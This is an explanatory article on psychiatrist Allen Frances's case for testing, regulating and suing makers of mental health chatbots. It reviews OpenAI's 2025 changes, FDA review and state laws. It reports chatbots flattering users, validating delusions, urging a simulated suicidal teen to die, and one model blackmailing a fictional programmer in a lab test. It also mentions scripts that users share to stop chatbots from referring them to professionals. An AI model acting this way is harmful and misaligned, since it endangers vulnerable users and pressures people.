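# Allen Frances on regulating mental health chatbots and holding AI companies liable

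## Allen Frances and the harm he wants prevented

Allen Frances (born 1942) is an American psychiatrist and professor emeritus at Duke University. He chaired the task force behind DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, and later became one of the best-known critics of overdiagnosis. Since August 2025 he has campaigned about artificial intelligence. Millions of people now use chatbots as therapists, and Frances argues that companies released them without checking whether they were safe for people with severe mental illness. He wants testing before release, monitoring afterwards, government rules, and lawsuits that make the companies pay for injuries.

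Before he turned to chatbots, Frances already believed that psychiatry treats too many people with ordinary troubles and neglects the severely ill. As chair of DSM-IV, he tried to keep new diagnoses out. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012), he still defended that caution as a guard against what he called "diagnostic inflation", and saw reason to question even the three changes that had loosened the manual, including the addition of Asperger's disorder. The 2025 critique *‘Adult ADHD’ and ‘neurodevelopmental disorder’* recounts that he has also publicly regretted the false "epidemics" of ADHD, autism and childhood bipolar disorder that followed DSM-IV. He makes a similar distinction between patients when he discusses chatbots. He thinks people with ordinary troubles mostly do well with them, but the severely ill can be gravely harmed.

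Frances had not planned to take up the subject. In Webb's *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy* (2026), an interview of 1 December 2026, he recalled being invited to write on whether chatbots would replace human therapists. He spent many hours on the piece. His granddaughter then suggested giving a chatbot the same prompt, and within seconds it produced a summary he judged almost as good as his own.

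Frances's first two publications on the harms were a survey of reported cases in the trade magazine Psychiatric Times on 15 August 2025 and *Warning* (2025) in the British Journal of Psychiatry on 20 August. *Warning* tells psychotherapists they will soon lose most of their healthier patients to chatbots. The survey began a Tuesday series, "AI Chatbots: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", which Frances presented in *Stay Updated on AI Chatbots With a New Series From Allen Frances* (2025). The magazine's author page, Psychiatric Times' *Allen Frances, MD*, lists chatbot articles up to 5 May 2026. Most have a co-author, so the wording is not always his alone. Frances's book for clinicians, *The Clinician's Survival Guide to the Chatbot Revolution* (2026), is due from Guilford Press on 22 December 2026. It covers how to ask patients about their chatbot use and how to turn a chatbot into a supervised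 assistant between sessions.

### From engagement to harm

Frances argues that chatbot makers put engagement first, meaning how often and how long people use the product, because screen time drives profit and stock price. Agreement and compliments keep users talking, so a chatbot built for engagement becomes sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong or in danger. *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), which Frances wrote with the psychiatrists Reynolds and Alexopoulos, calls the priority on engagement the industry's "original sin".

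A chatbot's agreement comforts someone with an everyday worry or mild depression, and is close to what a supportive therapist offers. But a patient with delusions needs reality testing, in which a clinician helps the person check a belief against the facts. A chatbot that validates the belief instead reinforces the delusion, and it is available at any hour. Frances sees the same danger in validating suicidal thinking and disordered eating. In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and Ms Beaver, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, write that validation helps with some problems but makes eating disorders worse, because the chatbot ends up agreeing with a distorted body image.

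He calls the result iatrogenic harm, medicine's term for harm caused by a treatment or whoever gives it. Much of his case depends on this term, because it implies that a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which nobody built for therapy, should meet the standards of a treatment since people use it as one.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has conceded part of Frances's argument. In August 2025 the company admitted that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" and had missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Frances welcomed the admission, with much distrust, in Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025). The admission does not establish why ChatGPT was so agreeable. For the claim that engagement is the top priority in all chatbot programming, the August survey of cases cites a page on "referral engagement rate analysis" from a business guide to marketing,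 which is thin support for a statement about how every large company trains its models.

The motive for the flattery affects the remedy. Developers also tune chatbots towards answers that users prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. If that accounts for most of the flattery, even a company with no interest in screen time would have to work hard to remove it.

Chatbots that were not designed for engagement would probably cause less of the harm Frances describes, but they would not end it. One of his own examples is Tessa, a therapy chatbot made to give mental health support to people with eating disorders. Professors developed it, the National Institute of Mental Health funded it, and the National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, launched it. None of them depended on screen time for income. In March 2023 the charity announced that Tessa would replace its telephone helpline. Frances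 and Beaver report that the chatbot recommended diets, vigorous exercise and frequent weighing to its users, and that the charity soon had to withdraw it. Some bad replies also don't involve flattery. A chatbot that lists nearby bridges for someone who has just voiced suicidal thoughts has missed a cue, and Frances himself attributes such mistakes to a lack of common sense.

Some quantitative evidence supports the claim that chatbots help with milder problems, though it only partly fits his argument. *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review on the American Psychoanalytic Association's website, reports the results of a 2024 meta-analysis of mental health apps. The roughly 5% of apps that used chatbot technology reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.74), compared with 0.28 for all apps. For anxiety, the chatbot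 figure was only 0.18. But most therapy chatbots in the research literature, such as Woebot and Wysa, used fixed rules to pick scripted replies. They could not improvise agreement with whatever a user typed, so their results are weak evidence on whether free-flowing validation is what comforts people.

### The benefits he grants, and the people he would exclude

Frances praises chatbots more than his headlines suggest. In *Warning*, he wrote that the recent chatbot therapy sessions he had reviewed were all good, some of them brilliant, and that he would have taken the therapist for a skilled human. He credits chatbots with wide knowledge and a good memory for past sessions. They cost little or nothing, answer at any hour, and people tell them things they would be ashamed to tell a clinician. He also thinks trainee therapists could practise on simulated patients, making their early mistakes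 without hurting anyone. In Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025), he and the computer scientist Pennington called ChatGPT a skilful therapist for mild symptoms, a helpful coach for everyday problems and a companion for the lonely.

Frances now puts scale first among the benefits of chatbots. He told Webb that a billion people need mental health help and that there are only about a million clinicians to provide it, figures he attributes to the World Health Organization. Training more clinicians could not plausibly close that gap, which is why he does not ask for a ban on chatbots.

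In the same interview, Frances said that some people should not use chatbot therapists at all until the products have proved much safer: those who have a severe mental illness or dementia, are prone to addiction, have long been isolated, or hold extreme religious or political views. He also approved of state and national attempts to restrict use by children and teenagers, but noted that many of them get around the controls.

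This list is broad, and parts of it are in tension with what he has granted. In December 2025 he counted lonely people among those who benefit from chatbots, and a year later he lists the chronically isolated among the people to protect. Both can be true if a chatbot eases loneliness in the short run and deepens it over months, but neither article offers evidence on when that shift happens. It is also unclear who would exclude the people on the list. Few extremists would identify themselves as such on a sign-up form, and Frances conceded in *Warning* that the disclaimers chatbots already carry will not stop the wrong people from using them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) give a narrower rule that a doctor could apply: generative AI should not substitute for care where there are active suicidal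 thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use.

Frances also has a professional stake. *Warning* describes AI as an existential threat to the profession of psychotherapy, and its recommendations are as much about keeping therapists in work as about keeping patients safe. He is open about this, and it does not make him wrong about the harm. He also acknowledges that the article's opinions and predictions rest "mostly on intuition and experience, not facts".

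### The Preliminary Report

*Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, a survey published in Psychiatric Times on 15 August 2025, is the closest thing to a body of evidence in Frances's writing on chatbots. He wrote it with Luciana Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025, using terms such as "chatbot adverse events" and "AI therapy incidents". They listed 30 products as reviewed, sorted the harms they found by type, and called the result "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had yet monitored chatbot harms systematically.

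Some of the cases are alarming. ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. Another chatbot case involved a man with no psychiatric history, who became convinced that he was living in a simulated reality and followed the chatbot's instructions to minimize contact with friends and family. The survey also includes stress tests, in which testers pose as vulnerable users. Other entries are padding. The survey's section on addiction contains a prediction but no cases. Two other entries don't involve patients. One concerns scammers who use chatbots to impersonate Social Security staff, and the other concerns a laboratory test in which a model threatened a fictional programmer with blackmail.

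A collection like this can establish that a kind of harm occurs. One well-documented conversation is enough to prove that a chatbot sold to the public can tell a psychiatric patient to stop taking her medication. Drug regulators similarly treat a handful of case reports as a reason to investigate further.

Frances and Ramos could not give a rate of harm, because they searched for harm and had no count of the people who used the same products without trouble or with benefit. Newspapers also pick the most dramatic stories. OpenAI has since published estimates of how many of its users show signs of acute distress.

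It also cannot establish cause. Frances put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025. If we assume that one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to software, 70,000 of those users would fall ill in a year by coincidence, though the true rate may differ. Some of them would type their delusions into ChatGPT and keep the replies. A few dozen news stories would therefore appear even if chatbots had made nobody ill, but coincidence would not explain the content of the replies.

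Well after the survey, a speaker at the Psych Congress Elevate meeting said there were numerous cases of AI-induced psychosis but still no epidemiological data to establish its cause or prevalence, HMP Global Learning Network reported. Most of the reported cases involved people with an existing vulnerability, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder or anxiety. This partly supports Frances, who says vulnerable people are the ones at risk. It also complicates his list of exclusions, because he considers chatbots useful for common complaints, including anxiety.

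Press coverage made the survey sound stronger than it was. Al-Sibai, in *Psychiatrists Warn That Talking to AI Is Leading to Severe Mental Health Issues*, an article for the technology site Futurism, wrote that Frances and Ramos had found at least 27 chatbots "documented alongside some egregious mental health outcome". The survey does not support this, because its list, which now has 30 names, is of chatbots "reviewed". Only three of the 30 are named in the examples of harm: ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika. The examples also name Microsoft's "Sydney", Grok and Claude, which are not on the list. Some examples, including a stress test of ten chatbots, do not name the product, so a few others on the list may also have misbehaved, but readers cannot tell which. At least one entry, Talkspace, is hardly a chatbot in the relevant sense, because it connects patients with human therapists by video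 and text message, as a guest explains in Hepburn's *What’s Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*.

Frances and Ramos are partly to blame for the misreading, because they follow the list directly with a remark about a "rogue gallery of dangerous chatbot responses". In October, the shortened print version, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), made this worse by dropping both the list and the word "anecdotal" and stating that studies "included approximately 30 chatbots". Eight of the August version's 40 references are Futurism articles, one of them by Al-Sibai, so the site was partly reporting its own earlier stories as a new analysis.

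### What he asks for

Frances takes drug approval as his model: trials before sale, expert review, and monitoring once the product is in use. He has little faith that Washington will apply it. *Warning* even says that AI is probably impossible to regulate, five days after the survey called for a regulator. This pessimism explains why he gives so much weight to lawsuits and public shaming, which he regards as the pressures most likely to move the companies. His demands, gathered from the articles written alone and with co-authors between August and December 2025, are these:

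- Companies should stress-test chatbots for safety before the public gets them, and show that they work.
- After release, companies should monitor their products continuously, publish all adverse effects and correct mistakes.
- Developers should put truthfulness ahead of engagement, and reality testing ahead of validation when a user is in danger. They should bring mental health professionals into training and screen for the users most at risk.
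- Governments should set safety and efficacy standards, create an agency to enforce them, and protect children and privacy.
- Professional associations should lobby for regulation, publish consumer reports based on stress tests, and endorse products that prove safe.
- Injured users should bring class actions, single lawsuits on behalf of many people who claim the same kind of harm, with penalties on the scale that tobacco and drug companies have faced.

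## Testing chatbots before release, and judging OpenAI's 2025 changes

Frances wants regulators to treat chatbots much as they treat new drugs. In the United States, a drug maker does preclinical research, runs randomized trials and submits the results to expert reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The drug's benefits must clearly outweigh its risks, and safety monitoring continues after it goes on sale. In their August 2025 survey for Psychiatric Times, Frances and Ramos applied this sequence to chatbots, from stress tests before release to monitoring and correction afterwards.

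The comparison has two weak points. First, a drug stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI keeps changing ChatGPT. It had updated the August 2025 version of GPT-5 by October, and by May 2026 the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. A year-long trial that began in August 2025 would have tested a version that was no longer available when the trial ended. Second, drug reviewers weigh benefits and risks for a stated condition, and a doctor decides who gets the drug, but ChatGPT has no stated condition or prescriber. Frances and Ramos do not explain how a reviewer should weigh help with a spreadsheet against the risk of reinforcing a delusion.

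Frequent updates are a bigger problem for trials than for stress tests, because a company can rerun a set of test conversations on every new version. The FDA's predetermined change control plans partly address this problem for devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will check them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance.

### Is FDA review optional?

Frances and Ramos wrote that the FDA's process for certifying chatbots is optional, rarely used, and so slow that bots are obsolete by the time they are certified. The FDA's documents support only part of this.

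Whether a chatbot needs FDA authorization depends on its intended use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. A company that sells a chatbot for such a purpose normally needs authorization first. But companies can choose what they claim their products do, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that many AI mental health tools are marketed as wellness apps. "Optional" is therefore wrong as a statement of the law, though it describes fairly well how companies behave.

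By November 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health, according to Mondaq. So there was no approved AI therapy chatbot that could have been "rarely used" or become obsolete. Frances's worry about speed is still reasonable, because the models change quickly.

The FDA has acted slowly since then. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative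 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it said was neither guidance nor a change of policy.

The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the FDA's proposal to grade risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Software that explains what depression is would presumably rank low, and software that directs a patient to change medication would rank high. Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA also suggests a "competency-based assessment", modelled on the exams and supervision physicians face, which is close to the stress testing Frances wants. But the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Frances wants both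 testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and his main complaint is that companies skipped the testing.

The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

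Even a strict policy might miss most of Frances's cases. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview, and that the agency had yet to authorize any device using generative AI. The agency has let some such devices into a pilot programme that waives authorization while companies collect real-world data. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. If nothing else changes, a company can avoid regulators by not claiming that its chatbot treats depression, even though it can reach far more depressed people than a company that makes that claim.

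### What a stress test can show

In the best-known stress test, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy in conversations with ten popular chatbots. Frances and Ramos report that several urged him to kill himself, and one suggested he kill his parents too. They also cite a Stanford study in which chatbots validated delusional beliefs instead of challenging them. They give no failure rates for either test.

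One bad reply proves that the danger exists. A test that finds no bad replies is harder to interpret, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Justin Angel, a software engineer whom Frances interviewed in *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (2025), put the rate of inconsistent answers at about 20%. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 50, a tester who tries ten conversations has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure, which is too many for a psychiatrist to conduct by hand.

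Testers can instead use software to simulate patients. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed Dr Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm, and Ms Stenqvist, a software engineer, about their project LLMPsych. Monperrus and Stenqvist propose simulated patients whose scripts follow real clinical presentations, such as psychosis or social isolation. Clinicians would design the scoring rules. Each test would run for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges, because a chatbot that answers well at first may gradually start agreeing with the patient as the patient pushes back.

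In an invented example of such a test, the simulated patient is a man who suspects his neighbours are spying on him. Early on he mentions a car parked outside. Later he complains that the chatbot is doubting him, and by the fortieth exchange he says that his sister is in on it and he will stop answering her calls. A good reply acknowledges that he is frightened, asks what else might explain the car, and encourages him to stay in touch with someone he trusts. A bad reply tells him that his instincts are right. Suppose the chatbot gives no bad replies in the first ten exchanges, two in the next 20 and nine in the last 20. Its overall failure rate is 22%, but the rate is 45% in the last 20 exchanges, when the man is most isolated. The chatbot would have passed a test that used only his first message. Testers would repeat the run many times, and again after every update.

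Monperrus and Stenqvist have not yet shown that their method works. They told Frances they still had to check with practitioners whether the simulations feel realistic and whether the scoring catches what a clinician would catch. They were also looking for a clinical co-founder, and one of their plans is to sell testing to AI companies. Frances called it the most promising approach he had come across, but said it was far too early to know whether it was feasible.

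Scorers also need a description of a good reply. *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025) includes one for suicidal users, which the psychologist Ursula Whiteside gave Frances. She wants chatbots to connect users with people and leave therapy to humans. The chatbot should first judge urgency, because someone who plans to act today needs a different answer from someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go. It should never give information about methods, should keep reminding users that it is a machine, and should urge them more firmly to contact a person as their distress rises. In an acute crisis, it should connect the user to 988, the US crisis line, and offer simple calming steps in the meantime.

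Whiteside also said that suicidal users get around such safeguards with scripts, shared online, that tell a chatbot to act as a named therapist and forbid it to refer them to professionals. A useful simulated patient would have to try these scripts too.

A chatbot could follow all of her rules and still not save anyone. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that there is little evidence that crisis-line prompts work. He knows of only one study of whether users act on them. About a third said they would, but nobody checked how many did. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel therefore argues for connecting users directly to services, including staff who book appointments.

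### What a trial can show

Only a trial can show whether users get better. *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (Hughes, 2026) describes Therabot, from Dartmouth College, as the first therapy chatbot based on generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group. Random assignment makes coincidence, which Frances's collection of cases could not rule out, an unlikely explanation.

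The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it showed that Therabot was better than waiting but not how it compares with a therapist. Research staff also read the conversations and could step in, which means the trial tested a supervised chatbot. Only about 100 people used it in the first four weeks, and even if none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 3%. A trial of people with depression, anxiety or eating concerns can't establish safety for people with psychosis, the patients Frances worries about most.

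Angel overstated this evidence when he told Frances that Therabot and Limbic had shown benefits similar to treatment by human therapists. The Limbic study he cited was observational and tested a support tool for people in group therapy.

Developing a therapy chatbot carefully can take years. Therabot's developers began in 2019, and in August 2026 the chatbot was still available only in approved research studies. Meanwhile, as Hughes notes, anyone can download apps marketed as AI therapists.

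### Screening, monitoring and correction

Frances and Ramos want screening instruments that identify people with suicidal ideas, psychosis, grandiosity, fanaticism, violent thoughts, isolation or a belief in conspiracy theories. Screening for rare conditions produces many false alarms. If one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, a screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would, among a million users, find 900 of the 1,000 people at risk and flag 9,990 others. Only about one flagged user in twelve would be in danger. Excluding everyone flagged would therefore deny the service to about eleven people for each person protected. A wrong flag does much less harm if it leads to a more careful reply and an offer of human help, which is a good reason to prefer Whiteside's graded responses to the filtering that Frances and Ramos propose.

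Monitoring should be easier for chatbots than for drugs, because the company can see the conversations. Insel describes a study in which the company Slingshot examined 20,000 real conversations with its therapy chatbot, Ash. A separate AI model marked 800 as high risk for suicide or self-harm, and Ash's built-in detector had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high risk. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those 80. The three failures are 0.56% of the 536 conversations that either the detector or the clinicians identified as high risk. Insel reports 0.38% because he divides by all 800, but the 536 is a fairer denominator, since clinicians judged most of the conversations the detector passed over not to be high risk. The detector missed 15% of the 536. Insel adds that the separate AI model may also have missed some high-risk conversations, and nobody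 knows what users did after they closed the app.

Slingshot published these numbers voluntarily. Frances wants reporting to be compulsory, which would require someone outside the company to define an adverse effect and check the count. The FDA may not do this even for medical devices. One attorney told MedTech Dive that the agency might end up relying heavily on companies for updates.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

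OpenAI has adopted parts of this procedure voluntarily. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), it announced reminders to take breaks, better detection of distress and an advisory group of experts. Three weeks later, Psychiatric Times published Frances's article about the announcement, headlined "OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm".

OpenAI had not admitted that. It wrote that it had withdrawn an update from earlier in the year that made the model "too agreeable". In a separate passage, it wrote that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, fallen short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Frances joined the two passages into a single quotation and left out the word "rare". OpenAI's admission is still significant, but failing to recognize a user's delusion is different from making the user ill.

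Frances also credited OpenAI with promising to stop "pulling for screen time". The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get what they came for, but in the next paragraph it said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. How often people return is part of engagement, so OpenAI had promised less than Frances thought.

Frances gave two reasons for distrust. The first was that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been deceptive before, he wrote, citing the company's shift from non-profit research to pursuing profit and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. The second was that no other big AI company had made similar changes. Yet he trusted OpenAI to act in its own interest. Bad publicity had frightened the company, and if fear of lawsuits made ChatGPT safer, the motive did not matter to him. This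 position is sensible, but fear gives a company reason to fix the problems outsiders can see, and most of the relevant conversations are private.

The parental controls that OpenAI introduced on 29 September fit his theory. They came after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. This combination of screening and human review is similar to what Frances wants. But the teenager has to accept the link, and OpenAI concedes in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that the safeguards are "not foolproof". The controls also do nothing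 for adults with psychosis.

OpenAI announced its most substantial change on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. In August Frances and Ramos had dismissed OpenAI's hiring of its first psychiatrist as a public relations gimmick, but the October change was much more than that. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* put these groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

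These figures show how many vulnerable people a general-purpose chatbot reaches, not how many it has harmed. Many of those users would have been in crisis anyway. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

The company measured its improvements in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
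|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most informative, and they show the smallest gains. A 39% reduction leaves 61% of the undesired replies in place, although such replies should be much rarer in ordinary use because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. OpenAI also defined what counted as a desirable reply. Its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any scoring, including the kind Monperrus and Stenqvist propose.

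The 27% score supports Frances's case more than anything he quoted from the August post. OpenAI had promised better handling of delusions on 4 August, but the GPT-5 version it released on 15 August, which it later used as its baseline, failed nearly three quarters of the hard cases about psychosis and similar conditions. The company would have found the problem before release if it had run this test. It has now added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It also reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations, so Monperrus and Stenqvist were wrong to tell Frances four months later that AI safety teams do not test for drift, though outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's test.

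Frances gave OpenAI little credit. In the November interview with Whiteside, he accused it of "meaningless public relations gestures", but ended by counting its promise to reprogram ChatGPT as an encouraging sign. Whiteside was more positive, and her coalition of suicide prevention experts had commended the parental controls and other steps while telling the company they were not nearly enough. In late December, Frances still considered safety standards grossly inadequate, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI in 2025* (2025).

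### Do newer models respond better?

OpenAI reported further gains on 14 May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The company described short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on its internal tests. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

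In a 2026 study, Slingshot, a competitor of OpenAI, tested ChatGPT versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 against its own chatbot, Ash. All of them handled direct questions about suicide well. Slingshot then used subtler prompts on suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, taken from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Insel reports that ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%. Using outside prompts makes the comparison harder to dismiss as rigged, but Slingshot still ran the test and had a product to sell. Insel gives no matching figures for versions 5 and 5.1, so we can't tell from his account whether ChatGPT was improving. The results do suggest that by version 5.2 OpenAI had dealt with direct questions much better than indirect ones.

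## Government rules, state limits on AI therapy and the role of psychiatric bodies

Frances took two positions on regulation in August 2025 that are hard to reconcile. He and Ramos called for a regulator in the survey for Psychiatric Times, but Frances wrote in *Warning* that AI is probably impossible to regulate and that "no one is really trying". *Warning* still ends with a call for professional bodies to campaign for better regulation.

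The two positions conflict less if they concern different things. The pessimistic passage in *Warning* is about slowing AI development as a whole. Frances thinks a rational species would do this, perhaps by heavily taxing the energy and water that data centres use, but each country is afraid of falling behind. A rule about how a chatbot must answer a suicidal user requires much less, and Illinois can pass one without China's agreement. Frances does not make this distinction. He also expects product rules to fail, and in his September article on eating disorders he and Beaver predicted that the European Union and China would loosen theirs to compete with unregulated American companies.

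His other reasons are lobbying and companies' threats to leave. The threats should matter little for this kind of law, because state consumer rules usually apply where the user lives. A company that moves its offices out of Illinois must still obey Illinois law when serving people there. Lobbying is a more serious obstacle. In *Chatbots Can Be Dangerous For Kids* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances called government regulation "a lost cause" under the current administration and wrote that rich donors had made meaningful legislation impossible. By then Utah, Nevada and Illinois had passed laws on AI and mental health.

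### What the executive orders did

Frances's account of President Trump's executive orders became more sweeping over time. In October 2025, he wrote in *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (Psychiatric Times) that an order had prohibited federal regulation and "strongly discouraged" state regulation. That December, he and two co-authors wrote in *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (Psychiatric Times) that the orders prohibited both. In March 2026, *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* (Psychiatric Times) stated that Trump had "blocked all federal and local regulation on AI".

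That is wrong about both levels of government. The main order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes the order that Trump signed in January 2025, which revoked President Biden's AI policy and told agencies to remove barriers to the industry. The January order pushed for deregulation but did not forbid agencies to regulate, and the FDA kept working on AI devices.

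The December order targets state laws indirectly. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws can lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. The order also asks White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

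None of this cancels a state law. As the Brennan Center explains, an executive order gives the Justice Department no new power to sue, so each challenge must rest on a federal statute or the Constitution. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting otherwise. Frances and his co-authors had relied on a CNN headline of this kind.

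Almost a year later, the federal government still had no statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

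But states can weaken their laws without a court order. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Frances is therefore right that the federal government is obstructing the states, though it has not blocked them.

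The patients Frances worries about most have the least protection. The order asks advisers to draft a bill and exempts child safety laws from it, but that exemption does not stop the task force from suing over those laws. It also does not cover laws that protect adults with psychosis.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the orders cannot do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Frances wants companies to report every adverse effect, so the bill as written could prevent a state from adopting one of his main demands. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November that more protective state laws should survive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the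 government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Replacing state laws with a federal duty of care would advance Frances's aims only if that duty covered psychiatric harm to users.

### What the state laws cover

Illinois has the strictest of the early laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy there, and a company may not offer or advertise therapy by AI. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it for support tasks such as keeping notes, if they review the output and take responsibility for it. If the AI works from a recording or transcript of a session, the patient must first consent in writing.

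The act does not let a professional use AI to:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- detect clients' emotions or mental states
- produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved.

Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation of its AI therapy law. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it reports that Illinois has "completely banned" AI for behavioural health.

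It is doubtful that the act covers ChatGPT. It defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and a regulator could argue that ChatGPT does this whenever it counsels a depressed user. OpenAI could answer that it provides a general assistant and has never offered therapy. Other states define the products differently:

| Law | Products covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Does it reach ChatGPT? |
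|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | AI programmed specifically to do a mental health professional's work, or presented as able to do it | Companies may not offer it, and professionals may use AI only for administrative tasks | Fines up to $15,000 | Probably not |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Chatbots that a company presents as therapy, or that a reasonable person would take for it | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect users' health data, limit advertising | Fines up to $2,500 per violation | Possibly |
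| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, detect signs of self-harm and refer users to crisis services | Action by the attorney general | Arguably |
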